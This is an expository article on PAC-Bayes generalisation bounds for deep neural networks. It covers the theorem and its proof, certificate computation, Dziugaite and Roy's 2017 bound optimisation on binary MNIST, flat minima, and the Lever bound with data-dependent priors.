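# Data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds for deep neural networks: how they are optimised and how tight they are

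## What a PAC-Bayes bound says, and why older bounds fail for large networks

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the error rate that a machine-learning model will have on new data. One can compute it from the training data, and it holds with a probability fixed in advance, such as 95%. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees of this kind. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over models, the prior and the posterior, which take their names from Bayesian statistics but have different meanings here. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a forerunner in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards.

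In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana obtained an informative bound for a neural network with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to do so for modern networks, which have far more parameters than training examples. They optimised the bound numerically and obtained upper limits of 16–22% on the error, compared with about 3% measured on held-out data. Later bounds are tighter mostly because they use better priors, which depend on the data distribution or on part of the data itself.

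### Risk, selection and the stochastic predictor

Let w be the weights of a network and D the unknown distribution of examples, each an input with its label. The risk R(w) is the expected loss on a new example from D. The empirical risk r(w) is the average loss on the n training examples. Under the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, both are error rates.

The theory assumes that the n examples are drawn independently from D. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the model. In his example of rain forecasting, the assumption is imperfect but seems reasonable for days that are far apart. The new data must also come from D, so the guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes.

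For one network fixed before anyone looks at the data, estimating the risk is easy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, gives

R(w) ≤ r(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Training spoils this, because it picks out a network precisely for its low r(w). Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the situation to choosing an archer for a competition on the strength of a single trial shot: with enough poor archers in the line, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. If there are M candidate networks, a union bound (adding up the M failure probabilities) covers them all. As Alquier (2021) shows in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, the only change is that ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The extra ln M is the cost of having selected.

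A network with real-valued weights has infinitely many settings, so ln M is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by using a stochastic predictor, also known as a Gibbs classifier. Training returns a distribution Q over weights, called the posterior, and the predictor draws a new w from Q for each prediction. Its risk R(Q) and empirical risk r(Q) are the averages of R(w) and r(w) over draws from Q. The bound applies to R(Q) and need not hold for any particular network drawn from Q.

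In place of ln M stands the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from a reference distribution P, the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over w drawn from Q, of ln( Q(w)/P(w) ),

where Q(w) and P(w) are probability densities. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as Q puts its mass where P has little. If P is uniform over M networks and Q sits entirely on one of them, KL(Q‖P) equals ln M, and the union bound's cost returns. If Q stays spread over many networks that all do well, the cost is lower.

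In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior P can be any distribution chosen without the examples on which the bound is evaluated, and the posterior Q can be any distribution at all. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the prior expresses belief, and the posterior follows from it by multiplying in the likelihood of the data. The PAC-Bayes bound remains valid if P is badly chosen, but it will be loose. As Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, it makes no sense to ask whether Q approximates the "true" posterior, since in general there is none. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, however, the best PAC-Bayes posterior is the Bayesian one.

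### The theorem and its proof

The theorem measures the gap between empirical risk and risk by the KL divergence between two coin flips, written with small letters:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality in 2001. The form in use today is due to Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. For every distribution D, every prior P chosen without the sample and every loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, all posteriors Q at once satisfy

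kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The most important property in practice is that the bound holds for all posteriors Q at once. The user can therefore look at the data, try many posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound, without further correction.

The proof is short, and later work on priors depends on one step in it. For a fixed w, the number of errors on the sample is a binomial random variable, so the expectation of exp( n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) ) over samples is a sum over the possible error counts k = 0, …, n. The unknown R(w) cancels, leaving terms of the form C(n,k)·(k/n)^k·(1 − k/n)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the binomial coefficient. Each of the n + 1 terms is a binomial probability, so the sum is at most n + 1. Maurer used Stirling's approximation to the factorial to lower this bound to 2√n for n ≥ 8, and numerical checks cover smaller n. A convexity argument extends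 the result to losses that take values between 0 and 1.

The next step, the change of measure, passes from one w to a whole distribution. Since kl is convex, Jensen's inequality bounds n·kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) by the average of n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) over Q. For any function f of the weights, a second use of Jensen's inequality gives

average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of exp(f) over P ).

With f(w) = n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)), the last term no longer contains Q. Whatever limit holds for it therefore holds for every Q simultaneously.

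The last step is to bound the average of exp(f) over w drawn from P, which is random because f depends on the sample. If P does not depend on the sample, we can find the expectation of this average by swapping the order and averaging over samples first. For each fixed w, the moment bound shows that the average of exp(f) over samples is at most 2√n, so the expectation is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the average over P then exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the theorem.

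The proof needs P to be independent of the sample in order to reverse the two averages. Suppose P was instead chosen using the sample, and both P and Q were put entirely on a network that had memorised 50,000 randomly labelled images in ten classes. The KL term and the empirical risk would both be zero, so with δ = 0.05 the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.02% on the error rate, when the true rate would be 90%.

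Maurer's modest but useful refinement replaces ln(2n) in the older bound with ln(2√n), and n − 1 with n. By Maurer's reckoning, a bound that held with failure probability 1/100 at n = 10,000 now holds with failure probability below 1/10,000. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) still lists as open the question of whether the ln(2√n) term can be removed entirely. Maurer showed that the moment is at least √n for coin-flip losses, so removing the term would take a quite different proof. The answer hardly matters for large data sets, because the term adds only about 0.0001 to the right-hand side at n = 60,000, compared with 0.08 at n = 30.

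### From the inequality to a certificate

Call the right-hand side of the theorem the budget c. The empirical risk and the budget are both computable, at least approximately, and the certificate is the largest error rate compatible with them:

kl⁻¹(q, c) = the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ c.

This inverse has no simple formula, but kl(q‖p) increases as p rises above q, so bisection or Newton's method finds it quickly.

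When the empirical risk is zero, the inversion has a closed form. Since kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), the certificate is 1 − exp(−c), which is almost exactly c when c is small.

Many papers use a looser form instead. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the theorem into

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(c/2).

This approximation is explicit and easy to differentiate. Dziugaite and Roy add that it still has a useful slope when the budget is so large that the exact inverse is flat. Near zero error, though, it gives a bound of order √c instead of c, which is much looser when c is small. The following figures are for zero empirical risk, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

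| Budget c | KL divergence that uses it up | Certificate by exact inversion | Certificate by the square-root form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 591 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 5,991 | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 29,991 | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 59,991 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 119,991 | 86.5% | 100% |

The gap narrows somewhat when the predictor makes mistakes on the training set. At an empirical risk of 2% and a budget of 0.01, exact inversion gives a bound of about 4.7% and the square-root form gives 9.1%. Well-trained networks usually have small empirical risk, where the gap is largest. Later work introduced closed-form relaxations that lie between the two as training objectives.

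The table also shows that a certificate of a few per cent needs a KL divergence of a few per cent of n. Once the divergence exceeds n, the certificate is above 63% even for a predictor with no training errors. A certificate of 100% or more is vacuous, since it holds for any predictor.

### The held-out test bound

A much simpler way to certify a predictor is to set t examples aside, train on the rest, and count the errors k on the held-out examples. The predictor does not depend on those examples, so k is binomial. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most the largest error rate p at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability at least δ. Langford considers this bound essentially perfectly tight. It also applies to a stochastic predictor that draws fresh weights for each held-out example.

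A slightly looser version, the Chernoff form, is easier to set beside the PAC-Bayes theorem:

kl( k/t ‖ R ) ≤ ln(1/δ) / t.

The square-root form follows from the Chernoff form by Pinsker's inequality. For a classifier with 38 errors on 100 examples and δ = 0.05 for each end of the interval (0.1 in total), Langford obtains an exact interval of 0.30 to 0.47 for the true error, while the square-root approximation gives 0.26 to 0.50. If the classifier makes no errors on t held-out examples, the upper limit on its true error is at most ln(1/δ)/t, which is 0.03% for t = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. With 200 errors on 10,000 examples and the same δ, the Chernoff form gives an upper limit of about 2.4%.

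The held-out bound is hard to match because it has no KL term. Its budget in the last two examples is 0.0003, and a PAC-Bayes bound on 60,000 training examples has a budget that small only if KL(Q‖P) is below about 9. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) considers the extreme case Q = P, where the predictor has learned nothing from the sample, so the sample works as a test set. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound then matches the Chernoff form except for the extra ln(2√n)/n. The paper also considers the general family of theorems obtained by replacing kl with any other convex function, and none of them reduces to the exact binomial bound when Q = P. So even with an ideal prior, a PAC-Bayes bound proved in the standard way is slightly looser than the exact bound from a test set of the same size.

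However, held-out examples cannot be used for training. Langford notes that for some combinations of algorithm and problem, training on the extra examples would have cut the error from 0.5 to 0. This drawback is serious when data are scarce and minor when they are plentiful. A bound computed on the training data can also be used to explain why a trained network does well on new data, whereas a test set only shows that it does.

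### Why counting parameters fails

The older theory sought that reason in the size of the model class. Its central quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension: the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give the resulting guarantee for two-class problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has a gap between risk and empirical risk of at most

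C · √( (VC + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for some constant C. Nothing here depends on which network training found, or on the data beyond their number.

Neural networks have a very large VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, which output max(0, x). It shows that the VC dimension of a network with W weights in L layers is at most of order W·L·log W, and it constructs networks that come close to this limit. The VC dimension therefore typically exceeds the number of weights, so the VC generalisation bound becomes vacuous roughly when the weights outnumber the training examples.

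Dziugaite and Roy found that a network reaches that point on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with only 72 hidden units in its first layer. At 784 pixels per image, that layer has 56,448 weights. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 examples, setting C to 1 and the VC dimension to no more than the parameter count gives a gap of 5.7, or 570 percentage points.

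Up to a constant, the VC bound is the best possible among bounds that depend only on the class and on n, so a cleverer proof of this kind could improve only the constant. Another problem, which Valle-Pérez and Louis point out, is that the VC dimension, and with it the bound, rises with the number of parameters, while the measured error of large networks tends to fall or stay level as they grow.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested what networks could fit, and so whether training used only a small, well-behaved part of the class. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks with the settings unchanged. These are their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images. "MLP" is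 a plain fully connected network, listed with its hidden layers and their width. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
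| MLP, 3 × 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, 1 × 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for them.

Inception's training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by about 14 points on the true labels and by 90 points on the random ones. The architecture, the number of examples and the training procedure are the same in both cases, so a bound on this gap that depends only on those things has the same value for both. To be valid on the random labels, that value must be at least 90 points, which makes the bound far too loose on the true labels.

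Zhang and colleagues drew the same conclusion about two other standard tools. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels, so for these networks it is close to its maximum. Uniform stability measures how much the output of training can change when one example changes, but it does not depend on the labels and so cannot distinguish true labels from random ones. Explicit regularisation does not explain why the networks generalise either. Turning off both cropping and weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

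*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why an appeal to hidden simplicity is not enough. If the effective class were simple, the gap between training error and true error would be small even on random labels. True error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would be high too, but in the experiments it is low. Bounds based on the size of the learned weights looked more promising, but Dziugaite and Roy found that state-of-the-art versions were also vacuous for networks trained in the ordinary way.

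This argument does not apply to PAC-Bayes bounds, because KL(Q‖P) depends on the posterior that training returns. On random labels in ten classes, every predictor has a risk of 90%. By the theorem, with probability 1 − δ, any posterior with zero empirical risk on 50,000 such examples must have a KL divergence of at least about 115,000. This minimum does not apply to true labels, so a posterior that fits them may lie much closer to the prior, though this has to be checked by computing the divergence.

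### The distance from a blind prior

In a typical computation both distributions are Gaussian. Take P centred at w₀ and Q centred at the trained weights w, each with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

If training moves each of Inception's 1.65 million weights by one standard deviation, the divergence is about 825,000. With 50,000 examples, the budget is then above 16, far too large for a useful bound. A budget of 0.1 would require the typical weight to move by less than a twelfth of a standard deviation. A larger σ shrinks the divergence, but it also adds noise to the stochastic predictor's weights, which eventually raises r(Q). If w₀ is chosen without using the data, say at zero, there is little range of σ that keeps both the divergence and r(Q) small.

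The theorem permits a much better choice of P. It holds for every D and every P, provided both are fixed before the sample is drawn, so P may depend on D in any way. Dziugaite and Roy's statement of the theorem has the same order of quantifiers. P could therefore be centred where training on a typical sample from D ends up, and if training ends up in much the same place on every sample, the divergence would be small. But nobody knows D, and the obvious source of information about it is the sample, on which P must not depend.

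## 2017: Optimising the bound directly

Even when the prior uses no data, the tightness of the bound depends heavily on the choice of posterior. Dziugaite and Roy gave every weight its own mean and variance and adjusted them by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. The method's two main components, noise in the weights and a penalty on the divergence from a prior, were by then more than twenty years old.

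### Noisy weights before 2017

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight of a small network with a Gaussian and learned its mean and variance together. They wanted to limit the amount of information in the weights, following the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest total length for a message that encodes both the model and its errors on the data.

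A noisy weight takes few bits to transmit, even though it has a variance as well as a mean. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value w from the posterior Q and encodes it with an agreed prior P, which takes −ln P(w) nats. Once the receiver has the weights and the errors, they can rerun the training, reconstruct Q and recover the random bits, which account for −ln Q(w) nats. The net message length is the average of ln( Q(w)/P(w) ), which is KL(Q‖P). The divergence had this interpretation before anyone had proved a PAC-Bayes theorem.

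Hinton and van Camp tried the method on a network that predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. Its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The same network scored 0.967 without noise or penalty, and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp reported that the network with the shortest description did no better than guessing. They also computed no bound on the error, and their prior would have invalidated a PAC-Bayes bound because they fitted it to the weights during training. The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians, and they didn't count its parameters in the description length.

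Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, used noisy weights to bound a network's true error. They trained a network in the usual way and then searched, one weight at a time, for the variance that lowered the training accuracy by a fixed amount, such as 1% or 5%, with the other weights fixed. Adding noise to every weight at once lowers the accuracy more, so they multiplied all the variances by a common factor to bring the total loss of accuracy back to the same amount. The posterior was a Gaussian with these variances, centred on the trained weights. The prior was a Gaussian with mean zero and one variance for all weights. They picked that variance from a list of candidates and used a union bound over the list to account for the choice.

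Their networks had two hidden units. One data set had 100 synthetic examples with 25 inputs, only one of them informative, and the other had 200 census records. The best earlier bounds for neural networks were vacuous on both, and the new ones were two to three orders of magnitude lower. During training, the bound fell and rose again roughly as the true error did, though it reached its minimum later than the true error on the first data set and earlier on the second.

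The method does not work for large networks. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, changing any one of them usually has a negligible effect on the training error, so the search assigns a very large variance to almost every weight. Adding that much noise to all the weights at once would ruin the network. Rescaling the variances by a common factor does not help, because the search does not distinguish the more sensitive weights from the less sensitive ones. Dziugaite and Roy give this as the main reason for replacing the search with gradient descent on all the variances at once.

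### The algorithm step by step

Their procedure first trains the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. The initial weights w₀ came from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. Training used batches of 100 images and made 20 passes through the data.

The posterior Q is a Gaussian with mean w and a separate variance sᵢ for each weight, and it starts with w at the SGD solution. The prior P is a Gaussian with mean w₀ and the same variance λ for every weight. The divergence is then a sum over the weights:

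KL(Q‖P) = ½ · Σᵢ [ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ].

The first term penalises moving the weight away from its initial value. The other terms together penalise a posterior variance that differs from the prior's, and they sum to zero when sᵢ = λ.

No single λ suits every problem, and the theorem does not hold if λ is chosen by looking at the data. A union bound again solves this. Dziugaite and Roy allowed the values λ = 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each about 1% below the last, and gave the bound for the j-th value a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so one may use whichever bound is lowest. The union bound adds 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) to the KL divergence. Their search started at λ = e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, where j is about 370 and the added term is about 12, which is small compared with the KL divergences they obtained, which were in the thousands.

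Next comes the search. It minimises

r̃(Q) + √(B/2), where B = [ KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln(100·ln(0.1/λ)) + ln(π²n/6δ) ] / (n − 1).

B is the budget, including the extra term for the grid. It follows an older form of the theorem, with ln(n/δ) and n − 1. The surrogate r̃(Q) is the average logistic loss, scaled so that it is never below the 0-1 loss. It replaces the error count, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere and so can't guide gradient descent. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. They also tried using B in place of the square root, which gives essentially the same form as Hinton and van Camp's objective, and the results did not differ.

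The average loss over Q has no formula, but one random draw gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. At each step the program draws a vector ξ of standard Gaussian noise and computes the loss of the network with weights wᵢ + ξᵢ√sᵢ. The means wᵢ and variances sᵢ appear explicitly in this expression, so the program can differentiate with respect to both, and it updates them and λ in the same step. Because every weight is noisy at once, a variance shrinks over many steps if noise in that weight raises the loss while the other weights are also noisy. The one-at-a-time search could not detect this effect. The optimisation ran for 200,000 steps.

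The last stage computes the certificate without the surrogate loss or the square root. After rounding λ to a value on the grid, Dziugaite and Roy drew m = 150,000 weight vectors from Q and measured the error rate of each on the training set. The average of these rates estimates r(Q), and a Chernoff bound with failure probability 0.01 gives an upper limit 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher. They then inverted the binary kl with five steps of Newton's method. With δ = 0.025, the certificate holds with probability 96.5%. The sampling took 150,000 passes through the training set, compared with 20 for the original training.

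### Why the prior has its centre at the initialisation

Langford and Caruana centred their prior on zero, whereas Dziugaite and Roy centred theirs on the random initial weights, w₀. This is valid because w₀ does not depend on the data, and they report that it led to much better bounds.

A rough calculation shows why. The paper's smallest one-layer network has about 471,000 parameters, and its initial weights have a typical size of 0.035, so their squares add up to about 580. If P is centred on zero, Q is centred on the initial weights w₀, and both have variance e⁻⁶, the divergence is about 118,000 before any training. That is more than twice the number of training examples. Reducing it to 5,500, or about 0.1 per training example, would take noise with a standard deviation of 0.23, about six times the typical size of an initial weight. If P is centred on w₀ instead, the divergence starts at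 zero and grows only as the mean of Q moves away from w₀.

Their own explanation is based on symmetry. Reordering the hidden units of a layer changes the weight vector but not the function that the network computes. A prior centred on zero has the same density at every reordered copy, while Q is concentrated around just one, which increases the KL divergence. Spreading Q evenly over all the copies would remove this increase, but nobody knows how to compute the resulting divergence for so many copies. Random initialisation already picks out one ordering, so a prior centred there avoids most of the problem if training preserves that ordering.

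This can only be part of the explanation. Dziugaite and Roy prove that averaging over a finite set of symmetries lowers the divergence by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries. For the orderings of 600 hidden units, that limit is about 3,240, which is small compared with 118,000. Dziugaite's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), argues more broadly that training is not expected to completely change the direction from the origin set by the initial weights.

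Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, tested separately how the prior's centre and the per-weight variances affect the bound. The networks had two hidden layers and 50,000 training examples, and the posterior mean stayed at the trained weights. On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to the initialisation made vacuous bounds informative, even when P and Q had the same variance for every weight. Learning a separate variance for each weight then tightened the bounds little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were vacuous.

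The centre of the prior seems to have mattered more than the hundreds of thousands of learned variances, though I would not dismiss the variances.

Pitas's further analysis suggested that the optimiser had missed better variances, and that requiring the noise to be independent across weights is itself a serious restriction. Dziugaite and Roy also optimised the means, which they say was necessary to get bounds as tight as theirs.

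### The results on binary MNIST

The experiments used MNIST, with 55,000 training images and the ten digits merged into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. All the networks were fully connected. The stochastic predictor's error rates in the table are upper confidence limits, which are slightly above the measured averages.

| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Test error, SGD network | Training error, stochastic | Test error, stochastic | KL divergence | Certificate |
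| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
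| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous (1.352) |

The certificates are about five to six times the stochastic predictor's test error but still far below the 50% error of guessing, even though the networks have 6 to 43 times as many parameters as training images. On the same task, a rival bound based on the size of the weights along each path through the network became vacuous partway through the first pass over the data. A penalty on the weights could keep this bound below 100%, but only when it also kept the training error at 20% or more, and the bound was then no better than guessing.

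From the smallest network to the largest, the number of parameters grows sevenfold, but the divergence grows by only about half. The certificates do not rank the networks correctly, since the three-layer network has the lowest test error but the second-worst certificate. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that symmetries may be partly responsible, because larger networks have many more of them and the computed divergence ignores them.

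The last row shows that the same network has a divergence 39 times as large when trained on random labels. A bound based only on the architecture cannot show this difference, because it is the same for both sets of labels. Hinton and van Camp had argued that a network generalises well when its weights hold much less information than the training outputs. Here the 55,000 two-class labels hold at most 55,000 bits, and the divergence is about 7,400 bits on the true labels and 290,000 bits on the random ones.

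The value of 1.352 is the square-root penalty alone, without the training error. A better search would have made it smaller. With random labels, the best choice is to set Q equal to P, which would make the divergence zero and the certificate about 52%. The search started from a network that had memorised the labels, and after 500,000 steps the training error had risen only to 11.2%.

### One certificate by hand

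Take the first row of the table. The divergence is 5,144, ln(n/δ) is ln(55,000/0.025) = 14.6, and the grid for λ costs about 12. The budget is therefore

B ≈ (5,144 + 14.6 + 12) / 54,999 ≈ 0.094.

The KL divergence makes up more than 99% of it.

The training error is 0.028. Trying p = 0.161 in the inversion gives

0.028·ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972·ln(0.972/0.839) ≈ −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094,

so the certificate is 16.1%. The square-root form gives 0.028 + √(0.094/2) ≈ 0.245. The exact inversion at the end thus removes more than eight points from the limit, at almost no computing cost.

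Training errors raise the certificate by more than their own rate. With the same complexity term and no training errors, the certificate would be 1 − exp(−0.094), or 9.0%, so the 2.8% training error rate adds about seven points. Around this solution, one more point of training error raises the exact certificate by about 1.9 points but the square-root form by only one. An objective closer to the exact inverse would therefore balance training error and divergence differently.

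### Flat minima

A flat minimum is a setting of the weights with a wide region around it where the training error stays low. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that such minima generalise well, because one can specify the weights with low precision and so with few bits. Interest in the idea revived shortly before 2017. Dziugaite and Roy cite Nitish Keskar and colleagues, who found that training with large batches tends to end in sharper minima and to generalise worse.

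Their working hypothesis was that SGD finds a good solution only if a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds it. In the KL formula, a weight's variance adds nothing to the divergence if the training error tolerates noise as large as the prior's, because sᵢ can then equal λ. A weight that tolerates only a tenth of the prior's standard deviation adds about 1.8. If all 471,000 weights of the first network were that sensitive, the divergence would exceed 850,000. It was actually 5,144, so fewer than 3,000 weights, or 0.6% of the total, could be that sensitive.

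A flat minimum far from the initialisation w₀ would still have a loose bound, because the divergence also depends on the distance from w₀. In their December 2017 talk *Deep Neural Networks*, Roy and Džiugaitė accordingly credited the result to the "size/flatness/location" of the minima. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows a limit of bounds that rely on flatness alone. For the models it studies, any bound that covers every minimum up to a given sharpness becomes vacuous once that sharpness passes a threshold.

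A well-known objection to explaining generalisation by flatness is that changing a network's parameters can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without affecting the network's function or its error on new data. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed this in 2017, as *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts. In a network of rectified linear units, for example, one can multiply the weights entering a unit by a positive number a and divide the weights leaving it by a, and the function stays the same. Sharpness in the ordinary sense therefore cannot determine generalisation.

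The KL divergence has the same defect. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* that rescaling the posterior of a network with a single hidden unit can make the divergence grow in proportion to a² without changing the predictions. The bound remains valid but becomes looser, so some of the looseness is avoidable. They devised an algorithm that finds the rescaling with the smallest divergence. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, and some vacuous bounds became informative. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead bases a PAC-Bayes bound on a measure of sharpness that does not change under reparametrisation.

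### What the experiment leaves open about SGD

The bounds apply to the stochastic predictor, whose test error is about twice that of the network trained with SGD. Guarantees for a single fixed network need further arguments, which were developed later.

The search also moved the centre of the posterior away from the SGD solution. To find out how far, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 weight vectors from Q and measured distances in units of the posterior's standard deviations. On true labels, none of the draws was as close to the centre as the SGD solution. They conclude that the region covered by the stochastic network contains the SGD solution. This test is fairly weak with 471,000 weights, because nearly every draw lies about 686 units from the centre, and a point passes if its weights have moved by somewhat less than one standard deviation on average. Pitas makes a related objection that measuring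 the flatness of a particular minimum requires holding the posterior mean fixed, since otherwise the variances describe the surroundings of a different minimum.

The certificates show that sufficiently large good regions exist near these particular solutions, but the experiment does not show that SGD favours flat regions. All the networks were trained using SGD with momentum, so there is no comparison with solutions found by another method, and the experiment covered only one easy task. Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD must find such regions under natural conditions. They suspected that one of these conditions is that the best possible error rate on the task is close to zero.

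## 2018: Priors that reflect the data distribution, made valid by differential privacy

The 2017 bounds measured the divergence from a prior centred on random initial weights, which contain no information about the task. Olivier Catoni's 2007 monograph had already introduced priors that depend on the data distribution D, which the theorem permits even though D is unknown. One way to use such a prior is to define it by a formula involving D and prove a limit on the KL divergence without computing the prior. Another is to learn the prior from the training data, using a method so insensitive to any single example that the bound still holds after a small increase.

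### Gibbs posteriors and the Lever bound

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, and again in a 2013 journal article, developed Catoni's idea for Gibbs posteriors. A Gibbs posterior Q has a density proportional to

exp( −τ·r(w) )

relative to some fixed base distribution. The name comes from statistical physics, where τ is an inverse temperature. At τ = 0 the posterior is just the base distribution, and as τ grows it concentrates on the weights with the lowest empirical risk.

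Their prior P has the same form with the true risk in place of the empirical risk, so its density is proportional to exp(−τ·R(w)). Nobody can compute it, but it is a legitimate prior, and it should be close to Q because r and R are close. To see how close, take a loss between 0 and 1 and write K for KL(Q‖P) and L for ln(2√n/δ). Adding the divergences in the two directions cancels the normalising constants:

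KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) = τ·[ R(Q) − r(Q) + r(P) − R(P) ].

The PAC-Bayes theorem itself limits both gaps on the right. In its square-root form, R(Q) − r(Q) is at most √((K + L)/2n), and r(P) − R(P) is at most √(L/2n), since P has no divergence from itself. KL(P‖Q) is never negative, so we can drop it and solve for K:

K ≤ τ·√(2L/n) + τ²/(2n).

Putting this back into the theorem gives the Lever bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

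kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ (1/n)·[ τ·√(2L/n) + τ²/(2n) + L ].

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, quote the bound with L instead of √L in the first term, which makes it slightly looser.

Everything on the right-hand side is known before training starts. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0008 at τ = 1,000, which makes the bound very tight. It then grows roughly as ½(τ/n)², reaching 0.19 at τ = 30,000, 0.52 at τ = 50,000 and 2.0 at τ = 100,000.

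### Why the Lever bound fails when τ is large

The right-hand side depends on τ and n but not on D, so the bound has the same weakness as bounds based on the size of the model class. If the Gibbs posterior can fit random labels in ten classes at some τ, the bound at that τ must allow an error of at least 90%, even for a network that fits the true labels and makes few errors on new images.

Dziugaite and Roy checked how much this matters by training a fully connected network on MNIST at a range of values of τ. On random labels, the network learned nothing when τ was below about 1,000 and overfitted heavily once τ exceeded the number of training images. The Lever bound rises at about the same point. On true labels, the gap between training and test error grew somewhat for τ between 10,000 and 1,000,000 and then shrank again, while the training error kept falling towards zero. The Lever bound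 was therefore vacuous at the values of τ that gave the best classifiers.

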